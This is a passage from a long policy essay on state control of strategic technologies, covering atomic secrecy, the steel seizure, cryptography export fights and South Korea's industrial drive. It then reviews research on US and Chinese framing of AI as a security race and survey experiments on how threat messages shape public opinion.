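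The act's rule on information went further. It defined "restricted data" as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it for power, unless the commission decided the data was safe to publish. Under ordinary classification, an official decides that a document is secret. Under the act, a weapon design was restricted as soon as it existed, even if a physicist with no government job had worked it out at home. A Physics World review of a book by the historian Alex Wellerstein uses his phrase for this reading of the act, which is that nuclear weapons information is "born secret". Anyone who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could face the death penalty, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate people before they gained access.

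No other country had the atomic bomb in 1946, so Congress was acting on a danger it expected. A Senate committee added the secrecy provision to the atomic energy bill in April, according to Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013). Two months earlier, the public had learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets. That sequence supports the idea that news about a rival leads to tighter control.

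Control was also unusually easy to impose, because the government had paid for almost all the work and already held the plants, so few private owners stood to lose anything. In 1954 a new act let private companies own reactors under license, but it kept the rule on restricted data, as *Security Classification of Information* notes. The government loosened its control of ownership as a civilian industry became possible, but it continued to control knowledge long after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

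### The steel seizure of 1952

The US government's attempt to seize the steel industry shows how courts can limit state control even in wartime, although steel was not a new technology. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to stop them. He argued that a shutdown would endanger American troops. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The government returned the mills, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks while the war continued.

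Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion rested on the lack of any law authorizing Truman's seizure, not on a finding that the danger was imaginary. Congress had declined to give presidents such a power in 1947. In a separate opinion that later judges have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress backs the action and weakest when Congress opposes it. Wilson could rely on the 1912 radio law. A president who used the Defense Production Act against an AI company would likewise start from a stronger position than Truman's, as long as the order stayed within the act.

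### Cryptography research in the 1970s

In late 2026 the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. The agency first came into conflict with outside researchers over cryptography in the 1970s. Until then, advanced cryptography had belonged almost entirely to governments. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method called public key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and a private key, which is the only key that can unscramble it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains that this lets people who have never met communicate in secret.

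In a 1979 speech, Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, warned that foreign governments might learn from American publications how the NSA broke their codes, and then improve those codes. He said published research might also expose weaknesses in the codes that the NSA made for the American government. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, reprints much of the speech in its account of how the agency responded to these risks.

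One method was the secrecy order. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to keep an invention secret if the head of a defense agency thought disclosure would harm national security. In 1978 the NSA obtained orders against George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had designed a cipher device, and against four inventors of a voice scrambler for radios. After press coverage, a new review board at the NSA found the Davida order unjustified, and Inman called it a bureaucratic error. He had approved the scrambler order himself when his reviewers disagreed, because he believed doubtful cases should be settled in favor of security. By 1980 the agency had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

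The NSA also tried to influence research funding. In April 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all work on cryptography. The foundation's lawyers had looked into a similar claim two years earlier and found no such law. The foundation agreed only to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals. Fred Weingarten, an official at the foundation, wrote in a memo at the time that the NSA was worried about its secrets but also seemed to want to keep its control over a growing field. His memo gives only one side's impression, but it suggests that a perceived security threat was not the NSA's only motive.

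In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a leading cryptographer, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The NSA wanted to pay for them itself. Adleman said he would not accept its money in the climate of the time, because he feared the agency might later classify his work.

Inman knew his legal powers were weak. He wanted authority like the Atomic Energy Commission's, but the House committee found "no shred of evidence" that ideas in cryptography were already secret by law. The Justice Department had also raised constitutional doubts about using export rules to restrict cryptographic ideas. Inman therefore turned to persuasion and told Congress that regulation would work only if researchers agreed to it.

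A study group of academics and officials took up the question. In securitization theory, the group was an identifiable audience for the claim of danger. The House committee complained that the group's public members had accepted the threat without seeing the evidence. But the group did not accept compulsory measures. In 1981 it recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, and they could ignore the NSA's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented even from this voluntary arrangement.

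### The Clipper chip and export controls

By the early 1990s, personal computers and mobile phones had created a commercial market for encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. According to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the FBI warned in a classified 1992 report that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for criminals. Officials now saw a threat from criminals and terrorists at home as well as from foreign governments.

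In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with legal authorization. Each chip had its own key. The government would split a copy of the key in two and give one half to the Treasury and the other to a standards agency, an arrangement called key escrow. During a call, the chip sent extra data that identified it. Authorized police could use this data to obtain both halves of the key and decrypt the call.

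Using the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many that it would become the standard. Kehl and colleagues report that two of the 320 public comments on the scheme were favorable. In a March 1994 poll, 80 percent of Americans opposed it. That year Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a flaw in the extra field. The field's check code had only 16 bits, so a computer could try about 65,000 combinations and find a false field that another chip would accept. The call would stay encrypted, and the police could not decrypt it.

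The administration then tried to get companies to build key escrow into software, with approved private organizations holding the keys, and used export controls to bargain. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and generally refused to license exports of products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. Many companies did not want to make two versions of a product, so export limits also weakened the encryption sold inside the United States. In October 1996, officials offered to allow exports of products with 56-bit keys for two years if companies promised to develop products with recoverable keys.

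Under the export controls, Phil Karn, an engineer, could export a printed book containing encryption programs but not a disk with the same programs on it. He sued and lost in Washington. In California, a federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained Daniel Bernstein from publishing his encryption program.

Key escrow faded after 1997, and in September 1999 the White House removed almost all limits on the export of ordinary commercial encryption. State control loosened even though the FBI and the NSA still saw a serious threat.

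### Why control of encryption failed

Accounts differ on what defeated key escrow. Kehl and colleagues, who oppose such controls, call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip and give much credit to a broad public campaign. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven participants in the dispute, from former NSA and White House officials to privacy campaigners. Most of the interviewees thought the decisive factor was the technology industry's fear of losing foreign customers, who would not buy products that the US government could unlock.

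These explanations are partly compatible, because the chip and the wider policy failed at different times. Blaze's work can explain why officials gave up on the chip, but they pursued key escrow in other forms for about three more years. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the court rulings mattered most. Yet Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the White House group on encryption, recalled that the group never treated the cases as important in its policy papers. The interviews took place more than twenty years later, and people from both sides had reputations to defend, but the interviews are still better evidence of motive than public statements from the time.

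Officials could not easily test the industry's claim. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, thought companies might have sold escrowed products abroad if each country had held its own keys, but he said nobody relied on the NSA for market research. Foreign governments strengthened the industry's case in 1997, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it.

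Knowledge of encryption had also spread too far for American law to contain it. By 1993, a software trade group had counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. Some officials reasoned that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for security that they buy an American product than an unfamiliar one from Israel or Russia. Controls were now doing less good and more harm, which can explain the retreat even if perceived threat stayed the same.

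The retreat was less complete than it looked. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA program to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. According to a British intelligence document, the agency's broader effort against internet encryption began around 2000. Jarvis and Martin suggest, but do not prove, that the NSA may have invested more in secret access because it had lost the public argument. A history based only on laws and published orders would miss this secret influence over what companies sell.

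### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, came to the United States in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military during the Second World War. In June 1950, at a time of intense fear of communism, the government withdrew his clearance for secret work, saying he had been a communist in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to return to China, officials seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks and then largely confined him to the Los Angeles area.

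The US government let Qian Xuesen leave in 1955, during talks with China over the return of each other's citizens. Within months he was helping to set up China's missile program, which he went on to lead. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had known him, later called his treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

American officials kept Qian away from secrets because they doubted his loyalty, and kept him in the country because they feared what he could take abroad. As a result, they lost his work and later lost him to China. These fears clearly led to the controls, but the controls probably made the danger worse. How much worse is uncertain, because Qian might have returned to China anyway, and Soviet engineers also gave the Chinese program a great deal of help in its early years.

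### South Korea's heavy industry drive

In South Korea an external threat led the state to direct private companies on a much larger scale. North Korea tried to assassinate President Park Chung Hee in 1968. The next year President Richard Nixon announced that Asian allies should do more to defend themselves, and in 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops, roughly a third of its force in South Korea. In January 1973 Park announced a drive to build up steel, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics, chemicals and other heavy industries, partly so that the country could make its own weapons.

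Most of the companies stayed privately owned. The state steered them with cheap loans from banks it controlled, tax breaks and protection from imports. The drive ended after the head of Park's intelligence service assassinated him in 1979 and the next government moved away from it.

In *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), the economist Nathan Lane compared industries that the government had targeted with other manufacturing industries before, during and after the drive. The targeted industries grew more, and their advantage lasted after the policy ended. Industries that bought their products also benefited. This is good evidence that a program begun for security reasons can change an economy for a long time.

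Comparing South Korean industries can show the effects of state support, but not whether the security threat caused the program, because every industry faced the same North Korean army. Testing whether it did would require a similar country that kept its American protection, or records of what Park would have done if the troops had stayed. Park also had other motives. Three months before the announcement, he had imposed martial law and begun to give himself almost unlimited power, and rapid growth could help justify his rule. Wealthy countries were also restricting imports of Korean textiles, which gave his government an economic reason to move into heavier industry.

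### Limits of the historical comparison

These cases are few and mostly American, and they are famous because a government did something dramatic. Technologies that alarmed officials but were left uncontrolled get less attention. In 1948 Bell Laboratories showed the transistor to the American military shortly before announcing it, and the military chose not to make it secret. A fair estimate of how often a perceived threat leads to control would have to include many such decisions. Writers can also choose cases that suit their argument. The R Street Institute, arguing against state control of AI, cites airline regulation and broadcasting, where control protected established companies, and leaves out atomic energy.

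The cases also differ from AI in who held the expertise. The Manhattan Project's scientists worked for the government, and the Navy had its own radio engineers and operators. Inman said in 1980 that the government had already examined every idea outsiders had produced in cryptography. The American government has no such lead over the companies that build the best AI models, so it would depend much more on the people it was trying to direct.

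Cryptography is still the closest of these cases to AI, because private researchers and companies held much of the knowledge and sold it around the world. But one person could write a useful encryption program and take it abroad in a book, whereas training a leading AI model requires enormous data centers, which officials can find and license much as they did the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Once someone has copied a finished model, however, recalling it is almost as hard as recalling a cipher.

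## Studies of official texts: how AI came to be described as a security matter and a race

In March 1917 Josephus Daniels called private radio stations a menace, and the next month the Navy began taking them over. Researchers have looked for similar language about AI in official documents and speeches. Their studies help show who describes AI as a danger or a race, and what they want.

### Security language in Beijing

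Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, examined official Chinese statements about AI and concluded that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter, or "securitizing" it, to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Tension between the great powers, the party's concern for regime security and China's long-standing anxieties about its technology all encouraged this language.

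Zeng supplies the motive that securitization theory leaves out and identifies an audience, mostly people whose effort Beijing needs. But official statements can't show whether a provincial government or a company acted because of the warnings or because of the money and promotions offered. Zeng warned that the security language could also backfire by turning China's AI industry inward, which would hurt its ambition to lead.

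According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials fear that China was losing ground to the United States and that chatbots could endanger the Communist Party's ideology and its hold on power. They responded by regulating generative AI, which produces text or images, while trying to speed up China's own AI development. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then caused similar anxiety in the United States. Zeng describes these reactions as a security dilemma.

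The article focuses on China's early reaction to ChatGPT, so it is better evidence for the Chinese side of the dilemma than the American one. It also shows how a single foreign product can be both an external threat and a threat to the regime. A rule making chatbots avoid political subjects would mainly address the threat to the regime, while support for Chinese developers would mainly address the danger of falling behind.

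### Threat and risk in American documents

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied the United States through 25 texts by government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the news media. They labeled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", then counted how often each code appeared and noted which codes appeared together. They wanted to separate the language of threat, in which a speaker names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional measures, from the language of risk, in which a speaker describes harm that might happen, usually without an enemy, and proposes continuing precautions.

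In President Biden's Executive Order 14110, "risk" accounted for 42 percent of the labels assigned to the text, "regulation" for 20 percent, and "militarization" for less than 2 percent. By contrast, the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times. "Militarization" accounted for 11 percent of its labels and "regulation" for 3 percent. Most of the threat language came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk language from Biden's, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this pattern inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's 2020 orders leaned toward risk language.

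The strength of a text's language did not match the degree of control it imposed. Biden's order required companies to report to the government under a law written for national defense, while the commission could only give advice. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that regulators already demand similar reports from drug makers and the aviation industry, so a government can ask for them without securitizing AI. They think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

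Many of the scientists in the study described AI as a danger to all of humanity. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* instead described a danger to the "free world" from rivals such as China. The two fears can support the same measure. If Washington makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models will also be harder for criminals to steal.

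The study covers only 25 texts, so it cannot show how common each kind of language is in Washington. The researchers looked for government documents that explicitly discussed security or risk, and their only news sources were CNN and *The New York Times*. Some results also follow from a document's subject. For example, "militarization" accounted for 44 percent of the labels in a Congressional Research Service report titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*.

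### One word in three political systems

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which words appeared in it together. They then scored each pair of words with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

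*score = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)*

Here *p(x)* and *p(y)* are the shares of windows that contain each word, and *p(x,y)* is the share that contains both. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. If each word is in 10 percent of the windows, both would be in 1 percent by chance. If both are actually in 5 percent, the score is about 0.54.

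In the European texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38). The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24), and words for testing and for filing with the authorities also ranked high. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to govern different things, with the European Union certifying a product, the United States trying to make a technical system reliable, and China protecting social order.

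The numbers support the conclusion only weakly. A single use of a word falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" appeared in 15 windows of the American texts, so that result seems to rest on one use of the word. "Stability" appeared in 135 windows of the Chinese texts, or about nine uses. It was nearly always close to *anquan*, but fewer than 6 percent of the windows that contained *anquan* also contained "stability". Chinese also makes safety and security hard to separate, whatever officials intend. The American texts included Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so it was not in force for the last year of the period. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts describe an ideal and may not match what officials do. Their Chinese result is believable mainly because Zeng, using another method, also found that Beijing's concern for regime security shaped its language.

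### Who promotes race framing in the United States

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used this fear to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. His notes for a hearing that year, captured by a photographer, included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies", according to AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023).

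The institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, traces the argument through later disputes. In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook claimed that proposed competition laws would endanger national security. Twelve former senior security officials then made a similar case in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in opposing a federal privacy bill. A premise of these arguments was that China was not regulating its own companies, but by then Beijing was enforcing competition law against Alibaba and Tencent and adding rules on personal data.

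Race framing also helped people who wanted public money. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The military contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they asked the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and the Pentagon's yearly AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its 2025 advice on the White House's AI plan, and used the rivalry to argue for data centers, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

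Others wanted to hold China back. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called in 2021 for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued for stricter controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips and whose interests are opposed to Anthropic's, uses the same language to argue against controls, saying that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

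In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians a state bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but the reason he gave was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them. The campaign shows what the industry asked for, but doesn't prove that the China argument persuaded him.

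These histories come from critics of race framing, who picked cases in which that framing served someone's interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy toward China. A company that profits from a warning may still believe it, and the warning may be true.

### The case that the race is real

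*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race but sets out who supports one and why. Altman and Amodei both argue that the world will be more democratic if democracies develop AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission similarly recommended to Congress a program to reach AGI. Politicians in both parties agree that falling behind would be damaging. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) quotes the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer warning that if America fell behind on AI, it would "fall behind everywhere". In a working paper from June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two AI races that nobody properly controls, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

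There is plenty of evidence of rivalry. In the *People's Daily* in 2025, Gao Wen, a Chinese scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models and train their own models on those answers.

Most critics accept that the two countries are rivals but object to the idea of a finish line. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader often helps its competitors catch up. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Supporters of racing can answer that an AI able to improve itself might turn a short lead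 into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson take this possibility seriously but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader. They also admit that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, though they think those technologies depend more on manufacturing skill than AI does.

Graylin takes a middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, saying the competition is real but the story of a single decisive finish is incomplete. A government that expects the loser to lose for good has reason to accept enormous setbacks, including losing researchers and court cases, to direct its companies, while one that expects a long competition has more reason to protect the conditions that keep its companies inventive.

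### Looser regulation and tighter security control

Describing AI as a race has weakened American rules that would protect consumers or make models safer, but it has strengthened controls that serve national security.

Trump's revocation of Order 14110 is an example of the first effect. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the decision by saying that the order had hamstrung American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country can become safer by giving up safety rules to dominate AI. Abiri agrees that AI poses national security problems but argues that they call for stronger rules.

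In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced export controls that restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Transformer, some officials believed that whichever country reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. The controls targeted China, but they also limited what American companies could sell and to whom. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the result as a "double-edged sword" for the industry. AI developers could hope for subsidies and light regulation, while chip and data center companies such as Nvidia and Oracle lost customers.

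The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had "Winning the Race" in its title, proposed to remove federal rules and discourage state-level ones, but also to speed up military purchases of AI and enforce export controls on chips more strictly. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, likewise paired light regulation with early government access to models.

Officials who believe in a race can cut regulation and increase state control without contradicting themselves if they think about whom each rule protects. A safety test for consumers slows a company down and gives the state no advantage over a rival, while early access to a model might give it one. A study that only counted the rules on AI developers would miss the increase in state control.

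Companies have also moved closer to the military without being ordered to. In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI and Google dropped bans on military uses of their AI, and Meta offered its models to the government for national security work. Describing AI as a race can give a company a patriotic reason for a decision that is also good for business, so a state may get what it wants without using its powers.

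Even on chips, the US government has not followed one policy. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this as a sign that the government has not consistently raced. Sacks would disagree, since he has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own, and that winning means having the world use American technology.

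### Self-reliance, AI Plus and "development and security"

Chinese leaders talk about AI in several ways, and each gives the state a different role. Xi's calls for self-reliance present dependence on foreign technology as the danger, because a country that buys its chips and software from a rival can suddenly lose access to them. This language supports government spending on Chinese suppliers and pressure on Chinese companies to use them.

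"AI Plus", the government's main program for AI, aims to spread a technology through industry, as the "Internet Plus" program of 2015 did. It is meant to strengthen the economy and help with an aging population, and has little to do with danger. But the government can encourage the use of AI and still control it closely. VandeHei (2026) argues in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials want widespread use that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy.

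The official phrase "coordinating development and security" allows officials to help a company and restrain it at the same time. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot, ERNIE, in March 2023, but could not offer it to the general public until months later, when regulators had finished their rules and given it a license. A government that cared only about beating the United States would have had good reason to avoid this delay, which set Baidu back in a fast-moving market.

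Xi uses gentler language with foreign audiences. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called AI development and governance a global effort and promised to help poorer countries, according to ABC News' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) reported that he also promoted open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and challenged American influence over the rules for AI. His speeches are meant to mobilize people at home and win partners abroad, so they are not a reliable guide to what Chinese leaders privately believe.

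### Whether China's leaders think they are racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in the paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke gave three reasons for this view: most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, its leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They concluded that the real race to AGI was between American companies.

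Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagree. They accept that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through its society, but say it has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They point out that China is also funding approaches that American companies neglect, such as AI modeled on the brain and AI in robots that learn from the physical world. On this view, people who look only for giant data centers will miss much of the Chinese effort. CSET's report *Wuhan's AI Development* states that the two countries are in a race to build AGI and that China's national government shares that goal.

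Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for its development in April 2023. The phrase can mean AGI in the American sense or AI that handles many different tasks. A few months later the *People's Daily* explained it in the more modest sense, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from April 2025 between someone who believes China is racing to build AGI and a skeptic. CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, disputes the common readings of the term.

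Spending is better evidence of whether China is racing than the wording of official texts. ChinaTalk's skeptic notes that when China's industry ministry funded work on "AGI", the projects planned data centers with 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The believer cites the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, for AI over five years, but that money was also for robotics, new materials and other industries. ChinaTalk judged the skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, and said that a sudden concentration of resources and a change in leaders' tone would be signs that China had begun to race.

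Some of this has changed since. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, though only to say that the country will "explore" paths for developing it. The state now owns part of DeepSeek, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which also found that Chinese developers generally understand AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) adds that some readers take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. These signs make it harder to argue that Chinese leaders ignore AGI. They are weaker evidence of a race, since a government may take AGI seriously mainly out of fear.

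Whether China is racing to AGI also depends on whether "China" means its companies or its government. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal, while officials have mostly talked about using AI in factories and hospitals. Leaders who are not racing to AGI can still feel threatened by American AI. Zeng explains the reaction to ChatGPT using only the fears of falling behind and of losing control over information, and either fear could lead to tighter state control.

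Arbel and Tokson argue that race framing may also be self-fulfilling, by setting off a security dilemma over investment in AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes a similar argument in *Beyond the AI Race*, and adds that the framing makes cooperation look like giving up an advantage. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. One complaint doesn't prove an effect on Chinese policy, but it suggests how such an effect could occur.

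### Whether the words caused the policy

Text studies cannot establish whether officials adopted a policy because they believed they were in a race or talked about a race to defend the policy. Sacks, for example, said that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. But DeepSeek released R1 the same day Trump revoked the order, so alarm about the model's success cannot have been why he revoked it.

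Private remarks are somewhat better evidence of officials' views. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had held with Biden's senior team came back to China, which suggests officials believed what they said in public. But these officials were talking to journalists near the end of Biden's term, more than two years after the administration introduced the main chip controls.

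Officials have also used the same words to justify very different policies. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to win the race, and Trump's officials allowed some sales for the same stated reason. Predicting what a government will do therefore requires knowing what its officials think winning means and which companies they listen to, as well as whether they believe in a race.

Some of the strongest acts of control came with very little text. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a letter without specifics, and the Chinese order on Manus was a single sentence. A study of speeches and strategies would miss both. To learn whether fear of a rival caused such orders, historians will need the drafts and messages officials wrote before deciding.

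## Surveys and experiments: what threat and race language does to public opinion

In securitization theory, officials must persuade an audience, which in a democracy may include the public. Researchers can test how the public reacts by randomly assigning some people to read a warning about a rival and others to read something else or nothing, then comparing their answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups is very probably due to the warning. An ordinary poll records what people think at one moment but cannot show what changed their minds.

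### Experiments with threat and race messages

In an early American experiment, most messages about an AI race had little effect. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told all respondents that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some then read a short news article. One version quoted a senior security official and called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely. A third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

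Everyone then judged two policies: investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and cooperating with China even if America had to give up some advantages. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. On average, people weakly agreed with both policies, and their views on one were almost unrelated to their views on the other (correlation of -0.05).

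This was a weak test of race language because even the people given no article had just read that an arms race was beginning. The Musk and Hawking articles contained the same warning about war, but only one changed opinion, so the effect may have depended on the speaker or on chance.

In September 2023, political scientists tested whether a Chinese threat brings Democrats and Republicans together, analyzing answers from 3,335 of them. Some read a warning that China was building a world-class military, stealing technology and subsidizing its companies, while others read no warning. The researchers attributed the warning at random to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts.

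Support for tougher policies, such as higher military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, and financial help for American companies in strategic industries, tended to rise in both parties whoever gave the warning. When the warning came from Biden, Democrats' support for limiting scientific exchange rose about a quarter of a point more than Republicans' on a five-point scale, which narrowed the gap between the parties. But the warnings did not reduce Democrats' and Republicans' dislike of each other. A similar experiment in 2019 by the political scientist Rachel Myrick found signs that warnings from the Trump administration pushed the parties further apart. By 2023 both parties saw China as a greater threat, which may explain the different result.

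The 2023 warnings changed what people wanted the government to do without significantly changing how threatening they thought China was. Many respondents already saw China as a threat, so the warnings may have worked as reminders. If so, officials can gain support for tougher measures by talking about a threat, even without making people feel much more threatened.

In another American experiment, on competition law, people worried particularly about rules that would disadvantage domestic companies against foreign ones. Technology companies had appealed to the same fear in arguing against new competition laws.

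Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, reminded some internet users in China of the AI competition with the United States, and others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They then measured how willing people were to share data with private companies, the central government and local government. Their main finding was that the reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies. They also conclude, less prominently, that the reminders can increase willingness to share data with the government.

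One possible reason for the difference is that many people already trusted the government. *Between security and convenience* (2021), an article on facial recognition, cites studies in which Chinese citizens trusted the central government more than private companies to run surveillance technology. People who already accept that the government holds their data have less room to change their minds.

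The reminders also strengthened the belief that data helps Chinese companies compete in AI. The effect on data sharing was strongest among men and college graduates, and Lee and colleagues infer from this that nationalism was probably the cause. This evidence is indirect, since men and graduates differ from other people in many ways. The groups were also fairly small. In its preregistered plan, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception* (Larsen, 2021), the team expected 2,400 respondents in groups of about 250 to 300. If half the people in each of two groups of 275 would share their data, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 8 percentage points about one time in twenty, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

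Sharing data with a company is different from accepting state control of it, but under China's 2017 intelligence law, the data may also reach the state.

Other experiments concern lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. *AI on the Battlefield?* surveyed 2,500 Americans and told some of them that rivals or allies were already developing such weapons. This raised support for American ones but did not change support for international limits. The paper concludes that security concerns can override moral objections. But a weapon built by an ally is hardly a threat, so some respondents may have decided instead that such weapons were becoming normal.

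Gallup found a similar shift in 2025 without randomly assigning respondents to groups. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39 percent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons, but 53 percent would support it if other countries developed them first. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, founded by Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the national AI commission.

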